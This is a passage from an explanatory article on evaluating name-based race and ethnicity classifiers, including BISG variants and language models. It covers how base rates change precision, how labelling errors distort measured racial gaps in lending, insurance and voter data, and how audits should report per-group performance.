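Precision depends on the population's ethnic mix even more than accuracy does. This is the full confusion matrix Xin and colleagues published for their 1,851,858 voters, transposed so that each row is a true group, as in the earlier tables.

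| True group | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | Labelled Other | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,126,267 | 82,036 | 15,313 | 1,815 | 12,737 | 1,238,168 | 91.0% |
| Black | 140,072 | 280,480 | 2,765 | 448 | 10,060 | 433,825 | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 12,409 | 3,983 | 74,506 | 380 | 2,496 | 93,774 | 79.5% |
| Asian | 6,533 | 1,836 | 1,087 | 17,907 | 4,089 | 31,452 | 56.9% |
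| Other | 22,671 | 11,346 | 6,997 | 6,298 | 7,327 | 54,639 | 13.4% |
| Total | 1,307,952 | 379,681 | 100,668 | 26,848 | 36,709 | 1,851,858 | |
| Precision | 86.1% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 20.0% | | |

The published version has the classifier's labels in the rows and a last column headed "Accuracy", which gives 73.9% for Black voters. This figure is precision, the share of voters labelled Black who are Black. Recall, the share of Black voters labelled Black, is 64.7% from the same counts, and the classifier labelled most of the other Black voters White. Reading the column as recall would overstate the classifier's performance for Black, Asian and "Other" voters and understate it for White and Hispanic voters.

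Bayes' rule shows why precision depends on the population:

precision(B) = P(B) × recall(B) ÷ Σ P(r) × P(label B | r)

P(label B | r) is the share of group r that gets the label B, and the sum runs over all groups, including B. When B becomes rarer, the numerator shrinks, but the part of the denominator that comes from members of larger groups wrongly labelled B does not.

### Moving the same error rates to a whiter list

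Among the Black and White voters in the matrix, the classifier labelled 64.7% of Black voters and 6.6% of White voters as Black. Of the 362,516 people it labelled Black in these two groups, 280,480 were Black, a precision of about 77%.

Now suppose both rates stay the same on a contact list with 3 Black people for every 74 White people. Out of 300 Black people, the classifier labels 194 as Black. Out of 7,400 White people, it labels 490 as Black. Only 194 of the 684 people labeled Black, or about 28%, are Black.

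The next table applies the same two rates to four populations. Accuracy here is the share of people whom the classifier correctly labels Black or correctly does not label Black.

| Population | White people per Black person | Precision of the Black label | F1 for the Black label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 1 | 91% | 0.75 | 79% |
| Xin's voters | 2.9 | 77% | 0.70 | 86% |
| US weights | 4.7 | 68% | 0.66 | 88% |
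| Contact list | 24.7 | 28% | 0.39 | 92% |

Recall is 64.7% in every row. As the Black share of the population falls, accuracy rises from 79% to 92%, because a larger share of the people are White and the classifier is usually right about them. Precision, the share of people labeled Black who are Black, falls from about 90% to less than 30%. F1 falls too, because it combines precision with recall.

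A ratio makes the calculation quicker. A Black voter in this matrix is about 9.8 times as likely as a White voter to get the Black label (64.7 ÷ 6.6, before rounding). Dividing 9.8 by the number of White people per Black person gives the number of correct Black labels for each wrong one, which is 3.4 among Xin's voters and 0.4 on the contact list.

The contact-list figure is probably too pessimistic for BIFSG, which uses people's addresses. A mostly White list is likely to contain people from mostly White neighbourhoods, where BIFSG labels fewer people Black. It would then mislabel fewer White people as Black, but it would also miss more of the Black people on the list. Fixed error rates are more realistic for a tool that uses only names and applies the same rule everywhere.

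As a group's share of the population shrinks, precision falls least for tools that rarely give that group's label to members of the larger group. In the balanced sample of Pipal and colleagues, 81.0% of the voters pyethnicity labelled Black were Black, but it also labelled 9.3% of White voters Black. With US weights, its precision would be about 56%. Haiku labelled only 0.3% of White voters Black, so its precision would fall from 95.8% to about 90%. Haiku makes so few of these errors because it leaves most people unlabelled, and it finds only 17% of Black voters.

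Calibration also changes with the ethnic mix of the population. In the same balanced sample, surname-only WRU gave 5,551 voters a top probability between 60% and 80%. These probabilities averaged 69.3%, but the most likely group was correct for only 47.6% of the voters. WRU's probabilities assume national base rates, and this sample has a much higher ratio of Black to White voters than the country does. Among voters with a top probability above 90%, the average was 93.9% and the label was correct for 93.0%, because a very distinctive surname points to the same group under either mix.

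### When recall changes as well

Recall doesn't depend directly on base rates, so it should be similar in two populations if each group's names are similar in both and the classifier uses the same labelling rule. Neither condition is safe to assume. For example, a classifier adjusted for a whiter population needs stronger evidence to label someone Black, which lowers its recall for Black people.

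*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports recall for a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. The Florida and North Carolina samples each have 2,500 voters from every group, so base rates in the samples can't explain any difference in recall between the two states.

| Group | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91.5% | 92.9% |
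| Black | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Hispanic | 93.1% | 81.2% |
| Asian | 60.4% | 74.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 78.0% | 78.4% |

The overall scores are almost identical only because a 12-point fall for Hispanic voters and a 14-point rise for Asian voters nearly cancel out. Part of the Hispanic difference may come from the address, since Hispanic voters in Florida are more likely to live in a county with many other Hispanic people. That is still a difference between the populations, and recall measured in Florida would mislead someone working with a North Carolina list.

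The same paper compares accuracy on 2,000 voters from each of four states. BISG with first and middle names scored 79.9% in North Carolina, 77.8% in Florida, 75.2% in Alabama and 70.5% in South Carolina. All 35 language models tested also did worse in South Carolina than in North Carolina. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of them, fell from 80.3% to 75.0%. Dasanaike expects models to do worse wherever groups have come to use similar names. That may explain the drop here, although the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

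The ranking of the classifiers also changed from state to state. Gemini 3.0 Flash beat BISG with first and middle names by 3.1 points in South Carolina but trailed it by 0.6 points in Alabama. Weighting by base rates can't reveal a change like this, so detecting it requires test data from the population in question.

Nationality tools show a larger version of the problem. Ye and colleagues compared NamePrism with EthnicSeer, a tool trained on Wikipedia names, using ten nationality groups. These are the averages of the groups' F1 scores, weighted by the number of names in each group:

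| Test names | EthnicSeer | NamePrism |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.751 | 0.700 |
| Email and Twitter | 0.571 | 0.831 |

Each tool scores higher than the other on names from the source it learned from. The two tests also have different mixes of nationalities, with British names making up about a third of the Wikipedia set and a tenth of the email and Twitter set. This difference explains little of EthnicSeer's drop in average F1 from 0.751 on Wikipedia to 0.571 on email and Twitter. Weighting its Wikipedia scores by the email and Twitter mix gives 0.735, and the rest of the drop comes from lower scores within the groups. For NamePrism, the new mix alone would have lowered the average to about 0.63, but the average rose to 0.831. These estimates only roughly separate the two effects because F1 itself depends on the mix, but the differences are too large for that to reverse the result.

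### Averages over people and averages over groups

A single overall score can count every person equally or every group equally. Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, published both scores for the classifier they used to add race to online résumés. They tested it on about 1.36 million names from sources including the US Census, Wikipedia and prison records.

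| Group | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Hispanic | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Black | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Average over groups | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The F1 score is 0.83 when averaged over people and 0.70 when averaged over groups. The average over people, called the micro-average, pools all the labels before calculating precision and recall. When everyone gets exactly one label, each wrong label counts as one false positive for the group it names and one false negative for the person's actual group. Pooled precision and recall therefore both equal accuracy, and so does micro-averaged F1.

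The macro-average gives every group equal weight, so Black and Asian names make up half of it. They can't have been much more than a quarter of the test names, because the classifier correctly identifies fewer than half of the people in those groups and still scores 0.83 overall.

Even the accuracy averaged over people applies to the test names, not the résumés. The classifier labels the 228,710 careers in the study as 65% White, 14% Black, 13% Asian and 8% Hispanic. If those shares were correct and recall for each group were the same as on the test names, accuracy on the résumés would be about 79%. The classifier probably undercounts Black and Asian people, so the true figure is probably lower.

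The macro-average is better at exposing a failure on a small group, but macro-averaged F1 still changes with the population because each group's F1 includes its precision. In the illustration above, the Black label's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.39 with no change in the error rates. The average of the four recalls, 0.66 in the résumé study, would not change with the population as long as each group's recall stayed the same. It equals the accuracy the classifier would have if the groups were the same size, which is why overall accuracy and average recall are equal in Dasanaike's balanced samples.

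A macro-average also depends on how finely a tool divides people. The F1 scores that Ye and colleagues report for NamePrism have an unweighted mean of about 0.73 over 13 broad nationality groups but about 0.63 over the 39 narrower ones, although the means weighted by number of names are nearly the same. Similarly, a study that split "Asian" into Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other names would get a different macro-average from one that kept a single category, even if both tested the same people.

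## What the errors do to studies and audits that use the labels

Most people who run a classifier want the labels to compare groups, for example to see whether Black borrowers pay more than White ones. A wrong label puts a person's price or vote into the wrong group's average. The measured gap can then be much smaller than the real one, or larger, depending on who is mislabeled.

### Where inferred race carries legal weight

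Xin and colleagues trace the CFPB's car-lending cases, which began in December 2013, when the agency and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing. By early 2016, the CFPB had also brought cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota's lending arm. Group statistics matter most under disparate-impact liability, which covers practices that harm a group without a legitimate business reason, whatever the lender intended.

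The CFPB's April 2026 rule abandoned that theory. It removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the agency had never before read the act this way, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. ABA Banking Journal (2026) links the rule to a 2025 executive order that told agencies to give disparate impact low priority. Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

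Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes one in the federal court for the District of Columbia. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, both of which NCLC helps to represent, filed the other on 29 October 2026, according to NCLC's press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that the legal fight was still under way at that point. The agency no longer treats an unjustified gap as a violation in itself, but intentional discrimination remains illegal, so inferred race could still serve as evidence of it.

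Regulation B covers credit, so the change leaves state insurance rules alone. A Colorado law of 2021 forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside consumer data or algorithms. Under a draft regulation from September 2023, life insurers would test themselves every year:

1. Infer each applicant's race with BIFSG.
2. Estimate the gaps in approvals and premiums between inferred groups, holding policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use constant.
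3. If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, test the individual data sources to find which ones contribute to it.

In 2024 the life insurers' trade association proposed loosening Colorado's draft framework to let companies choose their own control variables. Xin and colleagues still described the framework as a draft in 2026. Under the draft, the measured size of a gap would decide whether an insurer has to look further, so an error in that measurement could change the decision. New York's circular letter of July 2024 is less prescriptive. It encourages insurers to check for unequal outcomes, does not expect them to collect more data on race to do so, and accepts race "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

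### Why mislabelling shrinks a gap

Take one neighbourhood with two groups. Write y_B and y_W for the average outcome of its Black and White residents. Let e_B be the share of people labelled Black who are White, and e_W the share of people labelled White who are Black. The averages for the two labels are:

Black label: (1 − e_B) × y_B + e_B × y_W

White label: e_W × y_B + (1 − e_W) × y_W

Subtracting the second from the first gives the measured gap:

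measured gap = (y_B − y_W) × (1 − e_B − e_W)

The bias therefore equals the true gap times the sum of the two error shares, with the opposite sign. Chasalow and colleagues derive the same result for a classifier that has the correct probabilities and assigns each person to the more likely group. The result depends on the assumption that, within a group and a neighbourhood, a person's name is unrelated to the outcome, so Black people whom the classifier mislabels must have the same average outcome as other Black people.

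Both error shares depend on the base rates, so the same classifier shrinks gaps by different amounts on different lists. Among the Black and White voters in Xin and colleagues' confusion matrix, e_B is 23% and e_W is 11%, so a gap would keep about 66% of its size. With the same error rates on a contact list that has 3 Black people for every 74 White people, e_B rises to 72% and e_W falls to 1%, so the gap would keep only 27% of its size.

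Probabilities give better group totals than labels, but they can shrink the measured gap between groups even more. In the earlier list of 1,000 people with three surnames, if 70% of the Black people and 20% of the others are registered Democrats, whatever their surname, the true gap is 50 points.

| Surname | People | Probability of being Black | Registered Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 10% | 25% |
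| Second | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 40 | 80% | 60% |

Of the people labelled Black, 60% are Democrats, against 26% of the rest, a gap of 34 points. The usual alternative weights each person by their probability of being Black in the Black average, and by the remaining probability in the other average. That gives 35% and 26%, a gap of 9 points. The first surname shrinks the gap because its 900 bearers supply 90 of the 146 units of weight in the Black average, although nine in ten of them are not Black.

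### The registration gap in North Carolina

Pipal and colleagues measured this shrinkage on real voters by linking their North Carolina sample to party records. Among the 19,418 voters they could link, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. The table shows the gap, in points, that each method would have produced. BIRDiE, in the last column, is a statistical correction that requires BISG probabilities.

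| Classifier | Labels | Probabilities as weights | BIRDiE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| WRU, with county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| WRU, with census tract | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 | 20.6 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.8 | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.5 | | |

Using the labels understates the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting by the tools' probabilities understates it by 58% to 81%. Weighting understates the gap more than labels do for every tool where the two can be compared. Weighting by pyethnicity's probabilities understates the gap by 61%, even though those probabilities add up to nearly the right Black share.

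Missing labels cause a different error, which can enlarge a gap. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels put the difference at about 10.3 years. To explain the extra 6.0 years, Pipal and colleagues recalculated the gap using true race for only the voters Haiku had labelled. Mislabelling accounted for about 1.6 years and the exclusion of unlabelled voters for about 4.4. The Black voters for whom Haiku returned "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, against 50.1 for all Black voters, so those it labelled were younger on average than Black voters as a whole.

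Correcting the labels of the remaining voters can't fix this, because the people who would change the average are absent. When the researchers used pyethnicity to fill in the missing labels, the error in the age gap fell to 0.1 years, but the estimated registration gap went from 19.1 points too small to 26.2 points too small. Which tool does the least harm therefore depends on the outcome under study, so researchers can't choose a tool on accuracy alone.

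### How BIRDiE recovers the gap

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, uses the outcome itself as evidence. In the table of three surnames, the Democratic share rises by 5 points for every 10-point increase in the probability of being Black. If names have no connection with party within each race, the share rises only because more of the bearers are Black. Extending the line to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives Democratic shares of 20% and 70%, which are the true figures.

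The software gets there by repeating two steps, much like the method for estimating base rates from unlabelled names. With y for the outcome:

1. Update each person's probabilities with the current estimate of the outcome rates: P(r | s, g, y) ∝ P(r | s, g) × P(y | r, g).
2. Recalculate the outcome rates for each group, using the updated probabilities as weights.

In the example, the probability of being Black becomes 28% for a registered Democrat with the first surname and 4% for anyone else with that surname, instead of 10% for both. Weighting by these probabilities gives the true gap of 50 points.

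With all counties pooled, BIRDiE overstated the North Carolina registration gap by 1.2 to 2.9 points, errors small enough to be due to chance. But when Pipal and colleagues let the rates differ by county and used probabilities based only on surnames, BIRDiE understated the gap by 9.2 points in one specification and 12.0 in another. Half of the counties had fewer than 79 sampled voters, too few to separate Black from White rates when the probabilities are vague. When the probabilities also used census tracts, every specification came within 2.3 points of the true gap. An analyst without records of race can run several specifications and treat wide disagreement as a warning, though agreement doesn't prove that the estimate is right.

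Its assumption fails where a surname reveals something besides the person's own group. If a woman took her husband's surname, it can indicate his race, which is related to her politics. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* reports that, among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. BISG tends to classify the women with White partners as White, so the women it classifies as Asian are more Democratic than Asian women overall.

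BIRDiE inherits the error. It put the partisan gap between Asian women and Asian men at 9.4 points, when the figure from self-reported race was 5.2. Dasanaike also derived a formula for the bias that married surnames cause when a study weights by probabilities:

bias = m × (1 − m) × (a_o − a_m) × δ ÷ [m × a_m + (1 − m) × a_o]

Here m is the share of a group's women who have the surname of a husband from another group. The classifier gives these women's true group an average probability of a_m, and it gives the group's other women a_o. δ is the other women's average outcome minus that of the women with such surnames. The bias disappears if no women marry out, if the husband's surname doesn't lower the probability given to the true group, or if the women who marry out have the same average outcome as the rest. For the Asian partisan gap, the formula predicts an error of 1.4 points, a third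 of the 4.2 points that BIRDiE added, so it can underestimate the error. It predicts the largest errors where a group is small, as in Montana and Wyoming.

Discarding some surnames can make estimates more accurate. Using maiden names where the file revealed them, and otherwise ignoring the surnames of women who shared one with a partner, cut the error in the partisan gap from 4.2 points to 1.2. Dropping surnames makes most married women's individual labels worse, but it removes the link between surname and politics that biases BIRDiE's estimates. The same change raised the error in the turnout gap between Black women and men from 0.3 points to 1.0.

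### When errors follow the neighbourhood

Xin and colleagues found a larger racial gap in car insurance premiums when they used BIFSG labels instead of self-reported race. They assigned each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age group, gender and ZIP code. Premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using BIFSG labels.

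Mixing the groups should have had the opposite effect. To isolate the effect of mixing, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true group and then compared the labelled groups, which gave a Black gap of $1.71. The two-group formula, with the error shares from their confusion matrix, predicts almost the same figure, $1.76. The other half of the $3.42 gap must come from which people were mislabelled.

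Labelling errors can exaggerate a price gap, as an example with two invented neighbourhoods shows. The first has 900 White and 100 Black drivers, and everyone pays $30. The second has 300 White and 700 Black drivers, and everyone pays $40. Black drivers pay $38.75 on average and White drivers $32.50, a gap of $6.25. A crude classifier that used only the address would label everyone in the first neighbourhood White and everyone in the second Black, so the measured gap would be $10. The gap grows because the classifier labels Black drivers who pay $30 as White and White drivers who pay $40 as Black.

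BIFSG uses names too, but its errors go in the same direction. For every 100 White voters a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, the labels added about 18 more, and for every 100 extra Black voters they added about 22. (The paper defines this error with the opposite sign, but its figures match the confusion matrix only when read this way.) The labels make neighbourhoods look more segregated than they are, so a price that varies by neighbourhood appears more closely related to race than it is.

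After controlling for age and gender, the label still overstated the Black gap, at $3.26 compared with $2.55 by reported race. Adding the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment lowered these figures to $2.27 and $1.74, and the label still overstated the gap by about 30%. Without controls, the label understated the Hispanic gap, at $3.32 compared with $3.55 by reported race, and the Asian gap, at $1.77 compared with $2.04.

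These data are close to a worst case for enlargement. They set prices by ZIP code, age group and gender, so two people who match on all three pay the same whatever their race. Real premiums also depend on driving record and credit, which would weaken the link between address and price.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the error can have either sign. According to Xin and colleagues' summary, one part of the bias comes from differences between places and another from differences between groups within a place. If Black drivers in the invented example pay x dollars more than their White neighbours, the true gap is 6.25 + x dollars and the measured gap is 10 + 0.6x dollars. The labels therefore overstate the gap when x is below about $9.40 and understate it when x is higher. If Black drivers paid $6.25 less than their neighbours, perhaps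 because of a policy that favours them, the true gap would be zero but the measured gap would be $6.25.

The two North Carolina results fit this account. Black and White voters who live near each other still mostly register with different parties, so shrinkage within neighbourhoods is the larger effect. Apart from differences in age and gender, the insurance gap comes entirely from where people live. Chen and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on the probability threshold the analyst chooses for assigning a label.

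### When labels steer decisions

Some systems make decisions using inferred groups as well as measuring them. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders search results so that, at every depth of the list, each group's share is about the same as its share of all candidates. The study applied it to rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. The groups combined race with gender, and the labels came from name tools, including NamePrism and ethnicolr, or from a face-recognition program. For comparison, the study used people's stated gender and the race that paid workers perceived in photographs.

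The algorithm made the chess rankings fairer when it had correct labels. With inferred labels the rankings were much less fair, and with those from one name tool, EthCNN, they were less fair than the original ranking. EthCNN had labelled 15 White men and 2 Asian men as Hispanic men, and 3 Hispanic men as White men. The algorithm then counted the mislabelled White and Asian players towards the places due to Hispanic men, and the real Hispanic men ended up lower than in the original ranking.

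Among the founders, all five people whom the tools labelled Hispanic men were White or Asian. NamePrism mislabelled three highly ranked Black men, and the algorithm compensated for their apparent absence by moving two low-ranked Black men to very high positions. A few errors could have this effect because the groups were tiny, so the exact outcomes are partly luck. The equestrian rankings were closer to the fair version. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred groups in such algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. The errors they traced involve the small groups for which accuracy is lowest.

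Advertising platforms use inferred race to check who sees an ad. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to reduce bias in the delivery of housing, job and credit ads. Its system uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of an ad's audience and adjusts delivery in response. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) studied how the same kind of inference affects an outside audit.

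An outside auditor runs two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, half Black and half White, and compares the Black share of each one's viewers. Suppose the platform delivers one advertisement to 8.7% of the Black audience and 11.3% of the White audience, and the other to 10% of each. The Black shares are 43.5% and 50%, a skew of 6.5 points. If the auditor had to infer race, many people in the "Black" half of the audience would be White, and the measured skew would be smaller.

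The researchers proved that, in their model, inferred labels always understate any skew that exists and show no skew when there is none. In their sample of North Carolina voters, with a 50% threshold, 47% of the people BISG labelled Black were White and 14% of those it labelled White were Black. If a further 3% from other groups are counted as White, the skew of 6.5 points would look like 2.2. With an audience of 10,000, about 650 people see each advertisement, too few to distinguish 2.2 points from chance.

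Their correction uses error shares from voters whose race is on record to estimate the skew that would produce the platform's reported counts, then adjusts those counts before the significance test. In simulations, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. The correction treats the error shares as known exactly, so its results are probably less certain than they appear, and the researchers didn't try it on real advertisements. Their figure of 47% is roughly twice the error in Xin and colleagues' matrix for the same state, so the loss would be smaller with a better classifier.

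The proof that classifier errors can only shrink the measured skew assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, independently of those errors. Running both advertisements for the same audience cancels ordinary differences between neighbourhoods. But if the platform favoured some neighbourhoods for only one of the advertisements, the errors would be correlated with delivery and the measured skew could be larger than the true skew, as happened with the insurance gap.

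### The dispute over enforcement

The strongest objection to using inferred race in enforcement is that it can misstate the size of a gap. In 2015, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published a report on the car-lending cases with "junk science" in its title. Studies of mortgage data, which include applicants' recorded race, supported part of the complaint. Xin and colleagues cite two, one of them written for a lenders' association, in which BISG made the gaps look larger. They also cite a 2024 study of loan approvals in which it made them look smaller. A penalty proportional to a measured gap could therefore be too high or too low, and it would be impossible to tell which from the labels alone. Compensation is also a problem, because the agency has to decide which borrowers to pay, and individual labels are wrong far more often for Black people than for White people.

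Defenders reply that the law stops car lenders from recording race, so without an imperfect measure there would be no measure at all, and a lender could charge any group more without anyone noticing. They can also point to evidence that imperfect labels may still show the direction of a gap. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* partly supports their view, since its correction is meant to make such audits usable. Imana and colleagues also cite a study of Uber users by Rieke and colleagues, in which race inference got the size of disparities wrong but was still useful for finding their direction.

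Defenders can also point out that, within one neighbourhood, mislabelling shrinks a gap and can't create one, provided names have no connection with the outcome within each group. A regulator who compares only neighbours therefore tends to err in the lender's favour. That condition can fail, for instance if Black people with distinctive first names are poorer than other Black people in the same neighbourhood and pay more for that reason. Comparing only neighbours would also miss a lender who charges more in mostly Black areas, a practice that disparate-impact law was meant to reach.

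The evidence supports using inferred race to decide where to look for discrimination, but not to calculate a penalty. Xin and colleagues similarly call such tests a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also question whether inferring race is the only alternative to having no data on it. A trusted third party could hold people's stated race and run the comparison without showing the insurer that data, an approach that a UK government body has examined. Federal law already requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race, and Congress could extend that duty to car lenders.

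## How an audit should report performance across groups

An auditor runs a classifier on people who have stated their own group and publishes how often it was right for each group. Accuracy, precision and calibration all change with the make-up of the people tested, so the auditor has to publish enough for a reader to work out what the tool would do on a different list. The work goes best in this order:

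1. Write down the use: what someone will do with the labels, and to whom.
2. Describe the target population and estimate its make-up.
3. Find people from that population, or a similar one, who have stated their group.
4. Sample each group separately, so that the small ones have enough people.
5. Publish the confusion matrix as counts, with a column for people who got no label and a row for people whose group the tool can't return.
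6. Give recall, precision, coverage and calibration for each group, with intervals.
7. Put the score of a trivial classifier beside them, such as one that labels everyone White.
8. Reweight the results to the target population.

An audit should first state what the classifier is used for, because the use determines which errors matter. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) write that some choices in an evaluation change its results and others change its effects on people, including the people whose data the evaluators use. They want evaluators to document both kinds of choice.

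The extra row in step 5 can change the result a lot. Pipal and colleagues report a precision of 81.0% for pyethnicity's Black label, but they leave out the 2,000 voters in their sample who chose a category that no tool can return. The tool labelled about 24% of those voters Black, and counting them lowers the precision to about 72%.

An auditor of a hosted language model should also keep the model's version, the exact instruction and the raw answers, because the company can change or withdraw the model. The auditor can easily check whether the answers are consistent by repeating a run. When Pipal and colleagues ran 200 voters through Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time, it repeated all 95 of its labels and 101 of its 103 non-answers.

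### How many people to ask

The usual 95% interval around a recall of p, measured on n members of a group, extends this far on each side:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A random sample of 1,000 names from a list that is 3% Black, the share Ye and colleagues give for their contact lists, would include about 30 Black people. If the classifier identifies 65% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 82%. The auditor can't tell whether the tool misses about half of the Black people on the list or fewer than a fifth.

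| Interval around a recall of 65% | Black people needed | Random sample from a list that is 3% Black |
|---|---|---|
| ±17 points | 30 | 1,000 |
| ±10 points | 88 | 2,900 |
| ±5 points | 350 | 11,700 |
| ±3 points | 972 | 32,400 |

These are the numbers of answers needed, not the numbers of invitations to send. Lockhart and colleagues got replies from 14% of the scholars they emailed. At that rate, getting 11,700 answers would take about 83,000 emails.

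The formula is unreliable when a score is near 0% or 100%. If a tool labels 10 out of 10 people correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100% here. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use it in *meval*, their toolkit for testing medical-imaging models on different groups of patients.

Sampling each group separately is easy with a voter file that records race, and Pipal and colleagues simply drew 5,000 Black voters. It's much harder with a contact list, because nobody knows in advance which people on it are Black. An auditor might instead oversample the people whom the classifier labels Black, but then has to undo the oversampling in the arithmetic. Suppose a list of 100,000 people has 3,000 Black members, and the classifier labels 2,000 of them Black along with 5,000 others. The auditor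 questions one in ten of the 7,000 people with the Black label and one in a hundred of the other 93,000:

| | On the list | Questioned | Black people found | Black people after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 7,000 | 700 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not labelled Black | 93,000 | 930 | 10 | 1,000 |

The raw answers give a recall of 95% (200 of 210), but weighting them using each person's chance of selection gives the true figure of 67%. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Wadekar and Reiter on this correction.

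Even the weighted figure is imprecise, because it depends on the ten Black people found among the 930. Chance alone could move that number between about 4 and 16, giving a recall of 55% to 84%. A random sample of the same 1,630 people would measure recall about as well. Oversampling does give a better estimate of precision, at 29% plus or minus 3 points, compared with plus or minus 8 points for the random sample. A voter file from a similar population is usually a cheaper way to measure recall, provided that each group's names are similar in both places.

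On a mostly White list, the precision of the Black label depends heavily on how often the tool makes the rare error of labeling a White person as Black, so an audit shouldn't spend its whole budget on the small groups. Suppose the tool wrongly labels 3 out of 300 White people as Black. The Wilson interval for that error rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. With a recall of 65% and 74 White people for every 3 Black people, the precision of the Black label could be anywhere from 48% to 89%. Testing 5,000 White people and finding the same 1% error rate would narrow the range to between 67% and 78%.

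### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whom does the tool miss? | Recall, counting people without a label as missed |
| Whom does it wrongly tag? | Precision, reweighted to the target population |
| How large is each group on the list? | Calibration |
| Whom does it leave out? | Coverage by group |
| How large is a gap between groups? | The error in that gap, among people who stated their group |

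A clinic trying to reach its Black patients needs high recall, while a regulator sending compensation cheques needs high precision as well.

Calibration matters most for group totals because a total is a sum of probabilities. But a total can be right when probabilities that are too high in one band cancel those that are too low in another, so an auditor should also publish calibration for each probability band.

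The most common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, is a poor way to compare groups of different sizes. It averages the distance between the predicted and observed shares over all the probability bands, and Sutariya and Petersen warn that its value depends strongly on sample size. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives 20 people a 55% probability, the observed share will be about 9 points off on average, purely by chance. With 2,000 people, it will be less than 1 point off. A small group would therefore look badly calibrated even if the tool treated every group alike. Sutariya and Petersen's toolkit includes a corrected version of the measure, and others exist.

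An audit should report coverage, the share of names the classifier labels, in a separate column with a figure for each group, and state any probability threshold beside it. Sebo and colleagues warn that dropping low-confidence names from a gender study disproportionately removes people from Asian countries, which can distort its estimate of the gender gap.

A confusion matrix doesn't show whether the people a tool labels differ from the rest of their group in the outcome under study. Pipal and colleagues check this by comparing the average age of everyone a tool labelled Black with the average expected if labelling were unrelated to age within each group. For the traditional tools, the two figures differ by less than two years. The people Haiku labelled Black were 42.3 years old on average, about seven years younger than expected. Anyone who plans to compare groups on age, income or party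 should run the same check on that outcome.

### Scores adjusted for chance

The best-known chance-adjusted score is Cohen's kappa. As in the test of name embeddings, it divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people who coded political scientists for Pipal and colleagues agreed on race in 86.7% of the cases they could judge, with a kappa of 0.81, which implies chance agreement of about 30%. They agreed on gender 97.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94 and chance agreement of about 50%. Kappa makes the two tasks easier to compare because it corrects for chance agreement, which is higher with two genders than with several races.

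The adjustment can also hide what a user needs to know. Sutariya and Petersen use a pair of scores that Flach and colleagues proposed, in which b is the group's base rate:

precision gain = (precision − b) ÷ ((1 − b) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − b) ÷ ((1 − b) × recall)

These results come from Xin and colleagues' confusion matrix for North Carolina, limited to Black and White voters. The second row applies the same error rates to a contact list with 74 White people for every 3 Black people.

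| Population | Precision | Precision gain | Recall | Recall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters | 77% | 0.90 | 65% | 0.81 |
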